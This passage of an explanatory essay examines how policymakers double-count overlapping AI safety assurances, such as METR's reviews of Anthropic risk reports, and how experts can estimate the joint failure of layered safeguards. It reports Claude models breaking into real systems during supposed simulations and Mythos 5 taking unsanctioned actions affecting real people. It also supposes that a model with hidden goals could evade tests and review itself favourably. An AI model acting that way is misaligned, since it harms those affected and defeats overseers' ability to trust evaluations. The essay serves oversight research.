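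Real assurances may only partly overlap. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and listed the evidence it used. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that the same model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with Anthropic that both risks were very low. A later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed part of the company's August report.

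| Subject of the review | Material from Anthropic | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | METR's own tests, outside research, weeks of public use |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Report, non-public supplement, material from the sabotage review | METR's own tests, months of public use |
| Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | None |

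For automated research, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", and METR pointed out that this answer was compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. In the end, fifteen chose the lowest option, and one never answered the question directly.

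METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, during months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

A policymaker who saw only the two verdicts might count each as 3 to 1 and arrive at 9 to 1. Someone who read METR's reasons would give the company's report much less weight, perhaps little more than 1 to 1, and end up nearer 3 to 1. The first reader's mistake inflates confidence in the same way as correlation neglect, but it is a different error because the two verdicts rest largely on different evidence.

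METR based both of its reviews of Opus 4.6 partly on its measurements of how long a software task the model can complete and partly on the lack of serious trouble since the model's release. The reviews answer different questions, but a reader who took them as two independent reasons to trust the model would count some of that evidence twice.

Reviewers and developers also talk before they publish. METR dropped some objections to the sabotage report after Anthropic explained things privately, and it prepared a second version of the research review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make. Such exchanges should make both sides more accurate, but they also make their agreement weaker evidence than it would have been if the two had worked separately.

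Anthropic could veto publication of the research and misalignment reviews, although it didn't. A company with that power could block unfavourable reviews, so that the public saw only favourable ones. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on the research review, so people could have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### Same data, different conclusions

A reviewer can learn something new from a developer's own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of that report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

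*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A policymaker who dismissed METR's review because the numbers came from Anthropic would have missed this.

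Outsiders often can't check how much a review adds. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Audits required by law might make the evidence easier to compare, but they are still uncommon. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes this year's International AI Safety Report as finding that most risk management is voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law. A law could require an audit without requiring new tests, and an auditor who only checked the developer's results would add about as much as the reviewer in the minister's example.

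### Less visible connections

Tests can share a fault even when different people run them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems when they were supposed to be in a simulation. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. If several companies and agencies used tests from one supplier, a mistake in those tests could mislead all of them. Working with an outside evaluator can also reveal errors, since Anthropic found the fourth case only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

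Sometimes a model reviews a report about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk from that same model. If Mythos 5 had harmful goals and could hide them from the safety tests, it could probably also write a reassuring review. A favourable review from it would therefore do least to rule out hidden harmful goals, which are the most important risk to detect.

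The same report's headings also show how separate reassurances can build on each other. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Four narrower arguments support this, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify more confidence than any one of them, but the gain is smaller if a single mistake could undermine several.

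One evaluator can also inform several official bodies. METR has worked with five AI companies on risk assessments, is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A policymaker who hears the same conclusion from two of these bodies has good reason to ask whether they used the same tests, although these ties don't show that the bodies repeat METR's findings.

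Double counting can also exaggerate danger. In August 2026 the UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the same nine runs. A reader who treated the two reports as separate evidence would count eighteen bad runs when there were only nine.

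### Advice from an AI that has read the same documents

A policymaker might read several reports and then consult an AI system that has read them too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this kind of overlap mathematically. In the model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown number by averaging some of the clues in a common pool. The clues have independent errors. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how accurate both averages are, but she treats the errors in the two averages as independent and so counts the shared clues twice.

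Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher precision means a more accurate estimate. Write τ₀ for the precision of what she knew at the start, τ₁ for that of her own clues and τ₂ for that of the AI's. If T is the sum of all three, her expected squared error after taking the advice is

1/T + 2λτ₂/T²

The first part is the error she expects to make, and the second is the extra error caused by the overlap. Without the advice, her expected squared error would be 1/(τ₀ + τ₁). Comparing the two shows that advice makes her estimate worse when λ is above 1/2 and

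τ₂ < (τ₀ + τ₁) × (2λ − 1)

The AI's advice therefore does harm if she already has more than half of the AI's clues and the AI isn't accurate enough to make up for the double counting. If τ₀ and τ₁ are both 1 and she already has 80% of the AI's clues, the AI's precision, τ₂, would have to be above 1.2 for its advice to help her, so advice with a τ₂ of 0.5 does harm.

| What she does with the advice | Squared error she expects | True expected squared error |
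|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Allows for the overlap | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Treats it as independent | 0.40 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the advice makes her more confident and less accurate. If she had allowed for the overlap, the advice could not have hurt her accuracy. If she had held fewer than half of the AI's clues, it would have improved her accuracy even with the double counting.

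These results are theoretical and aren't based on experiments with policymakers. The paper does cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. The model assumes that people know how accurate the AI is, but real officials may trust it far too much or too little. The same mathematics would apply equally to a human adviser who had read the same reports.

### The Swiss cheese picture

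The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives policymakers the general advice that combining safeguards "strengthens overall protection". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, its holes are weaknesses, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The caption, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, says that several layers "can compensate for flaws" in single ones.

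Both statements are true of the three safeguards with hard cases, which each let through 10% of cases and together let through 3.7%. But the same picture would also fit three independent safeguards, which together let through only 0.1%. Where the artist draws the holes determines how often they line up, and a reader who sees them scattered may assume they rarely do.

The security company Aikido took the picture to mean that different layers have different vulnerabilities and give strong protection only in combination. One security company's interpretation is weak evidence of how officials read the picture. A simple test would be to show people the picture, tell them that each slice stops 90% of attacks, and ask what share gets through all three.

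The advice can also seem to have more support than it does. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the *Second key update* (2025) on a government website, and Hogan Lovells, Help Net Security and Aikido repeat the message of the 2026 report. An official who read about defence in depth in all four places would have read four accounts of one series of reports. The series does draw on many studies, and it includes warnings. Hogan Lovells, for example, notes its finding that current measures don't reliably prevent harm.

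### How officials weigh evidence

Researchers have tested how officials respond to new evidence, but not whether they notice shared sources. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, development practitioners and researchers the results of studies of development programmes. Before seeing the results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other groups and were more certain of those expectations, although they reported knowing less about the programmes.

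Participants changed their minds more after good news and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* describes this inattention as a new bias. An official with this bias might give a survey of 16 employees nearly as much weight as a much larger one.

These errors could add to the effect of correlation neglect. If good news led the minister to treat each 3 to 1 assurance as 4 to 1, and she also assumed independence, she would reach 64 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. This extrapolates from development aid, where good news means that a programme works, to AI safety, where it means that a model is unlikely to do harm.

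However, officials do respond to evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, where mayors and other officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs once they knew them.

### Distrust, caution and good advice

Some policymakers may trust AI companies too little. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites the international report's concern that commercial incentives discourage companies from being open. An official who distrusts a developer may disregard its report and even an outside review that contains new tests. Companies can also err on the side of caution. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

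Caution about new technology can hide the effect of double counting without removing it. Suppose a wary minister begins with odds of 9 to 1 against the model being safe. She receives three assurances based on the same tests, treats them as independent, and triples the odds of safety each time, reaching 3 to 1 in favour. A minister who began with even odds and counted the tests once would reach about the same figure, so the wary minister may look well calibrated. But if she had also counted the tests once, her odds would still be about 3 to 1 against.

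Advisers can help by tracing claims to their source. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that METR's public assessment leaves out most of the information it relied on, and urged Congress to obtain the full version. Naming the shared source may not be enough, because it did not stop the double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's newspaper study. An adviser who wrote "the review used the company's tests, so count them once" would spare the minister working out what the overlap means.

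## How should experts be asked about safeguards that may fail together?

An adviser can tell a minister to count the same tests only once, but somebody still has to estimate how often a set of safeguards will all fail together. When there are too few records to count joint failures, analysts use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people. Researchers have tried many ways of asking experts how strongly two things depend on each other, and some questions get much better answers than others.

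### Five ways to ask

The table applies five of these questions to the first two safeguards in the example with hard cases, where each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests. The third column shows the answers an expert would give if she knew the true figures.

| Method | Question | True answer | Step to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures? | 0.37 | Use the formula for two events |
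| Conditional probability | Of 100 requests that get past the first safeguard, how many also get past the second? | 44 | Multiply by the first failure rate |
| Joint probability | Of 1,000 requests, how many get past both? | 44 | None |
| Medians | What is the chance that a request is harder than the median for both safeguards, or easier than the median for both? | 53% | Assume a shape for the dependence |
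| Common causes | What could defeat both safeguards, how often does it occur, and how often does each fail when it does? | Certain kinds of request; 5%; 90% | Calculate joint failure for each kind of case and add |

A correlation, r, can be put directly into the formula for the probability that both of these safeguards fail, 0.01 + 0.09r. But a correlation of 0.37 between two rare failures is hard to picture. With three safeguards, even correct correlations for all three pairs would not determine how often all three fail together.

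Some analysts let experts answer in words instead. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review a method that Swain and Guttmann introduced in 1983 for human errors in industrial plants. The expert calls the dependence zero, low, medium, high or complete, and the analyst turns the word into a number K:

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (1 + K)

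K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If the second safeguard fails in 10% of all cases, its failure rate after the first has failed would be 14.5%, 23%, 55% or 100%, respectively. The true rate of 44% lies between medium and high, so an expert who chose one of those two levels would estimate joint failure at 2.3% or 5.5%. The method is easy to use, but it relies on the numerical judgment of the people who chose the values of K.

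Conditional probabilities need no such scale. The main danger with them is that people answer the reverse question. Suppose one safeguard fails in 20% of cases, another fails in 5%, and both fail in 4%. The second then fails in 20% of the cases where the first fails, and the first fails in 80% of the cases where the second fails. An expert who mixed these up would calculate the chance that both fail as 20% times 80%, or 16%, although the second safeguard fails in only 5% of cases. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) greatly improved people's answers by giving them a table of joint probabilities. Here the table would have four cells: both fail (4%), only the first fails (16%), only the second fails (1%) and neither fails (79%). The expert could see that 16% for both is impossible, because the two cells in which the second safeguard fails must add up to 5%.

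If experts are asked directly for the probability that the safeguards fail together, it doesn't have to be converted from another estimate. But people often overestimate the probability that several events will all happen, as Nilsson and colleagues found in a study using marbles, and a reviewer can't see an expert's reasoning from a single number.

The question about medians suits quantities that vary by degree. To use it here, we need a score for how hard each request is for each safeguard, with the hardest 10% getting through. Werner and colleagues think the question deserves more attention because it is easy to interpret and requires few assumptions. But an analyst who wants to turn the answer into a probability of joint failure has to assume how the scores are related. If they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an answer of P corresponds to a correlation of

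r = sin(π × (P − 0.5))

Suppose the hard 5% of requests all score above the median for both safeguards, and the scores of the other requests are unrelated. The true answer is then 52.6%, barely above the 50% that would indicate independence. The formula turns this into a correlation of 0.08 between the scores, which implies that both safeguards fail in about 1.3% of cases, when the true figure is 4.4%. These safeguards fail together mostly on a few extreme requests, so a question about the median, which splits all requests in half, misses most of the risk of joint failure.

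In *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2024) used a related question in a study of building maintenance. They asked experts to imagine two randomly chosen buildings, one with a newer ventilation unit than the other, and to estimate the chance that the newer unit also had fans in better condition. The researchers note that such questions may not suit rare events.

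Experts can start by listing causes that could make several safeguards fail together. *Statistical Dependence through Common Risk Factors* (Van Dorp, 2003) models dependence this way. In a version that Werner and colleagues describe, an expert says how much less uncertain she would be about a project's length if she knew whether it would rain. If her range shrinks from ten days to five on average, rain accounts for half of the uncertainty. Any such list can omit causes. The mechanics who judged a shortened fault tree overlooked more than half of the missing failures, so a list also needs an estimate of how likely joint failure is from causes that nobody has named.

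### How accurate are the answers?

Asking people directly for a correlation worked best in the main experimental comparison, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which tested six methods in two studies. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or a share price and a stock index. The direct question gave the most accurate answers and the least variation. Participants also found it the easiest method, and it seldom led them to contradict themselves.

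Of the six kinds of question, those asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Questions asking for joint probabilities produced the least accurate answers, which often implied impossible correlations. Training and experience with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question.

An earlier pilot study by Clemen and Reilly (1999) shows how large the errors can be. They asked 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of investments. The students estimated each correlation directly, answered a concordance question like the one about buildings, and predicted one return's percentile from the other's. The table shows the students' average answers, converted to correlations.

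| Pair | True correlation | Direct | Concordance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US stock indices | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average error of a single answer | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Difficulty, from 1 to 7 | | 3.00 | 3.76 | 3.78 |

The three methods were equally accurate here, and the direct question's only advantage was that it was easier. All the students had encountered correlations before, which probably helped. They ranked the pairs correctly on average but underestimated the two strong correlations whichever way the researchers asked.

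An expert who misjudged the correlation between the two safeguards by 0.25 would put it at 0.12 or 0.62 instead of the true 0.37, and so would put the chance that both fail at 2.1% or 6.6% instead of 4.4%. Either estimate is closer to the truth than the 1% from assuming independence. But people can see share prices move together every month, and they may be much worse at judging failures they have hardly ever seen.

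Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested longer chains of conditions. They sent 14 researchers and graduate students two sets of data about air pollution and emissions from power plants in Alabama. A week later, half answered conditional questions for the first set and questions about correlations and their ratios for the second. The other half did the reverse. In the hardest conditional question, participants had to estimate how often pollution would exceed its median when emissions from five groups of plants all exceeded theirs.

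With the first set, which came from real measurements, the average error was 0.23 for people who judged correlations and 0.43 for those who judged conditional probabilities. With the second set, in which the researchers had altered the relationships, the errors were 0.46 and 0.49. Neither method was clearly better when the researchers compared each person's complete set of correlations with the true set. Errors tended to grow with the number of conditions, but this trend was clear in only one of the four combinations of data and method.

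Some results favour conditional questions. Werner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Revie and colleagues that compared five techniques on pairs of quantities such as male and female life expectancy. The most accurate asked people to suppose they knew one quantity exactly and then give a range for the other. Specialists disagree about what Gokhale and Press (1982) found. Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that people with statistical training can judge a correlation fairly well from a scatterplot, while Werner and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained statisticians struggle.

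Practice does not follow the experiments closely. Werner and colleagues found 53 applied studies in which experts had judged dependence, and these often asked for conditional probabilities because the answers can often go directly into the analyst's model. A correlation may be the better way to ask about two safeguards, but for three, the chain rule also requires how often the third fails once the first two have failed, which questions about pairs cannot provide. A sensible compromise is to ask for conditional probabilities as counts of cases, which people tend to find easier than percentages, and to use the simpler questions as checks.

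### An elicitation for three safeguards

Suppose an engineer has to estimate how many harmful requests will get past a chatbot's training, request filter and answer filter. She and a facilitator first agree on what counts as a case and as a failure. A case might be any harmful request that users send next month, and a safeguard fails if it would let that request through. Without this step, a 10% failure rate could mean a share of requests to her and a share of users to someone else.

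Before giving any numbers, she lists conditions that could defeat more than one safeguard. All three safeguards learned from the same examples, so she includes languages that are rare in those examples and requests split across many messages. She adds an outage that would switch off both filters. Naming the causes first resembles the hint that made Enke and Zimmermann's participants think about the intermediaries, which greatly reduced their correlation neglect.

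Tests have shown that 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests get past the first safeguard. The facilitator first asks the expert to describe those 100. She thinks about 45 would be kinds of requests that the training examples barely cover, and the other 55 would be ordinary requests that slipped through by chance. The second safeguard was trained on the same examples, so she expects it to miss 41 of the 45 unusual requests and three of the 55 ordinary ones. She therefore estimates that it would miss 44% of the harmful requests that get past the first.

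The facilitator now asks about those 44 requests. Since 41 of them are unusual, she expects the third safeguard to miss 37 of these and to catch the three ordinary ones. Her answer is 37 out of 44, or 84%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

0.10 × 0.44 × 0.84 = 0.037, or 3.7%

The form should tell the expert to consider only the requests that got past the earlier safeguards, because later safeguards don't affect requests that have already been stopped. The British admissions service's advice similarly told applicants when they would need their second choice. If she gives the second safeguard's overall rate of 10% again, the form should ask for a reason. She can still assume independence, but she has to write that assumption down, as nuclear engineers do when they enter a beta factor of zero. A bare list of the three failure rates would encourage her to multiply them, as the memory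 aid did in the marble experiment.

The engineer gets the right answer because the example assumes she has an accurate picture of the hard requests. A real expert might be badly wrong about them, so an expert's answers need checking.

### Checking the product

The Fréchet bounds allow a joint failure rate anywhere from 0 to 10%, or from 0.1% to 10% if dependence can only be positive. An estimate of 3.7% falls within either range, but so would most wrong estimates. Her second answer sets a tighter limit, because all three safeguards can't fail together more often than the first two do. Joint failure therefore can't exceed 10% × 44%, or 4.4%.

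The facilitator can use this limit by comparing the product with a direct estimate, which the engineer should write down before she starts on the chain. If she wrote 6%, the third safeguard would have to miss 136% of the requests that got past the first two, which is impossible, so at least one of her answers is wrong. She may have overestimated how often all three fail together, or 44% may be too low. If she wrote 2%, the third safeguard would have to miss only 45% of those requests, and the facilitator could ask why it would catch most of what two similar safeguards had missed. If she wrote 0.1%, she probably multiplied the safeguards' separate miss rates.

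She can also give the correlation, r, between the first two failures. With failure rates of 10%, P(B given A) is 0.1 + 0.9r, so a correlation of 0.2 implies 28% instead of her 44%. She should try to find out why the two answers differ before averaging them, which may help, as it did in the experiments by Clemen and colleagues.

For another check, someone splits the requests into hard and ordinary ones. If 5% are hard, each safeguard misses 90% of these and 5.8% of the rest, and the failures are otherwise independent, joint failure is

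0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ = 0.037

The split also has to match the measured failure rates. If an expert thought the safeguards missed 10% of ordinary requests and 90% of hard ones, that would imply an overall failure rate of 14%, which is inconsistent with the test results.

The engineer already had hard requests in mind when she answered the conditional questions, so if she also does the split, her two results will agree even if she is wrong about those requests. It would be a better check to have the split done by a colleague who hasn't seen her answers.

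Experts have reason to revise their answers when two questions about the same correlation produce different estimates. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* (Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues, 2017), four behavioural scientists estimated the correlation between intelligence and school performance at a special school. One estimated 0.73 for autistic pupils, but her answer to a concordance question implied 0.61. The researchers showed the experts such differences and invited them to revise their answers. Such feedback is especially useful for judgments about dependence because, as Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles note in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, links between uncertain quantities often affect a model's results in unexpected ways.

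### Experts who learned from the same sources

Asking several experts usually helps. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging correlation estimates from more people improved accuracy much more than averaging estimates that one person made using more methods, although each added estimate helped less than the one before.

But experts who share training and sources will share mistakes, and anyone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation commits correlation neglect again.

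*Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a way to quantify the effect of a shared source. In its model, each judge copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on private information. If everyone is equally competent, the correlation between two judges' votes is π². Five experts who each defer to the same test report half the time would therefore have a pairwise correlation of 0.25. By the earlier formula for equally good advisers, they would be worth about 2.5 independent experts. If they deferred 80% of the time, they would be worth only 1.4.

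Experts who share sources do not always make strongly related errors. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured dependence in expert judgments collected at Delft and found less than might be expected, though they warned that more sensitive measures might reveal more. The facilitator therefore needs to find out what each expert relied on instead of assuming a level of dependence.

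Suppose five experts estimate the probability of joint failure at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 4% and 6%, and the first three all rely on one report of tests run on each safeguard separately. A plain average gives 2.3%. If the facilitator first averages the three estimates based on the report, then averages that figure with the other two, the result is 3.5%. This rule prevents a source from gaining weight only because more people have read it, but it is crude, because the shared report might be much better evidence than anything the other two experts have.

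The order in which experts' probabilities are multiplied and averaged also matters. Suppose one expert's three probabilities are 10%, 12% and 15%, and another's are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their estimates of joint failure are 0.18% and 5.4%, which average 2.8%. Averaging the answers to each question before multiplying gives only 1.9%. The lower figure is wrong because it ignores that failures are evidence for the more pessimistic view, as with Carlsmith's and Soares's probabilities.

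Experts can safely discuss common causes of failure as a group, and the discussion may turn up one that most members had missed. But each expert should give numerical estimates privately, before anyone hears a senior colleague's estimate, because one confident person can dominate a group that has to reach consensus.

Facilitators sometimes give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the facilitators know but the experts don't. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that skill at judging single quantities is a poor guide to skill at judging how quantities depend on each other. The best-calibrated person in one of their groups was among the worst at judging dependence. When they weighted people by their accuracy about dependence, a combination of two participants scored 0.95 out of 1 in one condition, compared with 0.66 for an equal average of all seven. However,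 they chose the weights and scored the results using the same answers, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

Relevant seed questions can be hard to find. Ramousse and colleagues had so little data about ventilation units that they tested their five building experts on rainfall in three Dutch towns. Weighting the experts by their scores made little difference, and estimating rainfall well would not have shown that they understood fans and air filters. For AI safeguards, a company could ask seed questions about older filters that it has already run on the same requests.

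### Reporting a range

A single figure of 3.7% doesn't show how unsure the engineer is about the hard requests. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues gave each of their experts 20 stickers, each representing 5% probability, to place along a scale of possible correlations. The session took 40 minutes. The engineer could use the same method to estimate the share of requests that are hard, since that share affects both of her conditional probabilities.

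In the table, each safeguard always misses 90% of hard requests and 10% of all requests.

| Share of requests that are hard | Stickers | Second fails, given the first | Third fails, given both | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 16% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 6 | 30% | 75% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 6 | 44% | 84% | 3.7% |
| 8% | 4 | 66% | 89% | 5.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the stickers, is 3.1%. She could report that about 3% of harmful requests will get past all three safeguards, with plausible values from 0.8% to 5.8%. She should also report that the estimate would have been 0.1% if she had assumed the safeguards fail independently, and that the separate failure rates alone allow anything up to 10%. A reader can then see how much of the estimate comes from tests and how much from her judgment about hard requests.

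The range leaves out her uncertainty about the 90% miss rate on hard requests. If 5% of requests were hard and each safeguard missed only 70% of them, the joint failure rate would be 1.7% instead of 3.7%. If a 70% miss rate seems plausible, she needs a second set of stickers to show her uncertainty about that rate.

Drawing her two conditional probabilities independently would make the range too narrow, because both rise with the share of hard requests. Starting from that share also avoids this problem, which Carlsmith noticed when he drew values for his premises at random.

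Experts' agreement justifies a narrower uncertainty range only if they had separate grounds for their estimates. If five engineers all base their estimates on the same report, their agreement does not reduce the uncertainty in that report.

### Could the procedure make estimates worse?

Without data, conditional questions only move the guesswork, because someone who doesn't know how much the safeguards' failures overlap has to guess 44% and 84% instead of 3.7%. But the questions also show which data to collect. If the company sends 1,000 harmful requests to the first safeguard and passes the 100 or so that it misses to the second, the second safeguard's measured failure rate on them will usually be within about 10 percentage points of 44%. Testing each safeguard on a different set of requests can't measure that rate, however large the sets are.

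Such a test covers only the requests the company thought to include. An attacker who searches for weaknesses will send a higher share of hard requests than the test does, so the engineer would still have to judge how much higher.

Experts may also overcorrect. An engineer who has just listed a dozen common causes might answer 80% and 95%, which would give a joint failure probability of 7.6%, about twice the true figure. A company that believed this estimate might drop a layer worth keeping. The evidence is mixed on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate correlations. Clemen and Reilly's students underestimated strong correlations, but two of the five building experts tended to give correlations that were too high. Those who gave high correlations had to revise some answers several times to make them mathematically possible, and one complained that the limits kept him from expressing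 his experience.

The hardest problem is that joint failures may be too rare for anyone to score the experts' estimates. If three safeguards each miss one request in 10,000, and all three miss the same request one time in a million, a company would need millions of test requests to see more than a few joint failures. It could still score experts on weaker safeguards, or on conditional questions about failures that happen more often. Neither would show how well they judge the rare joint failures, because those may have different causes.

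Dependence also complicates the scoring of experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines cases where the answers to an expert's seed questions are related. If she is wrong about all of them in the same direction, she may be biased, or one surprise may have affected every question. A single set of questions can't always show which. Twenty seed questions about one filter may therefore reveal little more about an expert than a few questions about unrelated systems.

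### A test on researchers and policymakers

None of these experiments asked people about AI safeguards, but researchers could adapt them fairly easily. They would build stacks of three real filters and run each stack on 100,000 requests to measure how often the filters fail together. In every stack, each filter would miss about 10% of requests. In some stacks the filters would fail almost independently, and in others they would share training examples and fail together on about 3.7% of requests.

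Participants would see the separate failure rates and a description of how the filters were made, and estimate joint failure for one stack of each kind. The researchers would randomly assign them to different versions of the question:

- no instructions, with a calculator
- a direct estimate, without a calculator
- a correlation for each pair
- conditional probabilities
- a list of common causes, followed by conditional probabilities

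The last two versions would show whether the list adds anything. Payment would depend on accuracy.

The naivety parameter χ would be a poor measure here, because someone who averages the failure rates and answers 10% would score −1.75 for the dependent stack, which looks like the opposite of neglect. Comparing a person's answers for the two stacks solves this:

neglect = 1 − (answer for the dependent stack − answer for the independent stack) / 3.6

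The answers are in percentage points, and 3.6 is the true difference between the stacks.

| Participant | Independent stack | Dependent stack | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0 |
| Multiplies the separate rates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Averages the rates | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Treats every stack as dependent | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1 |
| Sees the difference but answers too high | 5.0% | 8.6% | 0 |

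The measure has to be reported with the size of the errors, because the last participant shows no neglect but is still far from the truth. A good procedure would bring neglect close to 0 while leaving estimates for the independent stack near 0.1%. A procedure that raised the estimates for both stacks equally would only have made people more worried.

The researchers could test whether errors come from correlation neglect or missing data by telling half of the participants how often the second filter fails on requests that get past the first. Participants who only lacked that figure should improve a great deal, while those who don't see why it matters would keep multiplying the two filters' separate failure rates.

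Participants' estimates may improve without changing their decisions, so they should also choose which of two safeguards to add to an existing one. As in the earlier comparison of alignment techniques, the safeguard with the higher failure rate would be the better choice because its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard.

Policymakers would need a different task, since they seldom see failure rates. They could read three favourable reports on an AI model and state how likely the model is to be safe. For half the policymakers, all three reports would rest on one set of tests, and for the other half, each report would rest on its own set. Some participants in each half would also get an adviser's note explaining how many separate sets of tests there were and how to count them. If the note helps, it should lower confidence when the reports share tests and leave confidence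 unchanged when they don't.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. The 2025 survey of AI experts had 111 respondents, and dividing that many among five versions would leave about 22 per group, enough to detect only large differences. The researchers could first test all five versions on several hundred students, then give AI researchers only the best one and the version with no instructions. They would also need many different stacks, because if every dependent stack failed due to the same gap in the training examples, a participant who guessed that gap by luck could look skilled on all of them.
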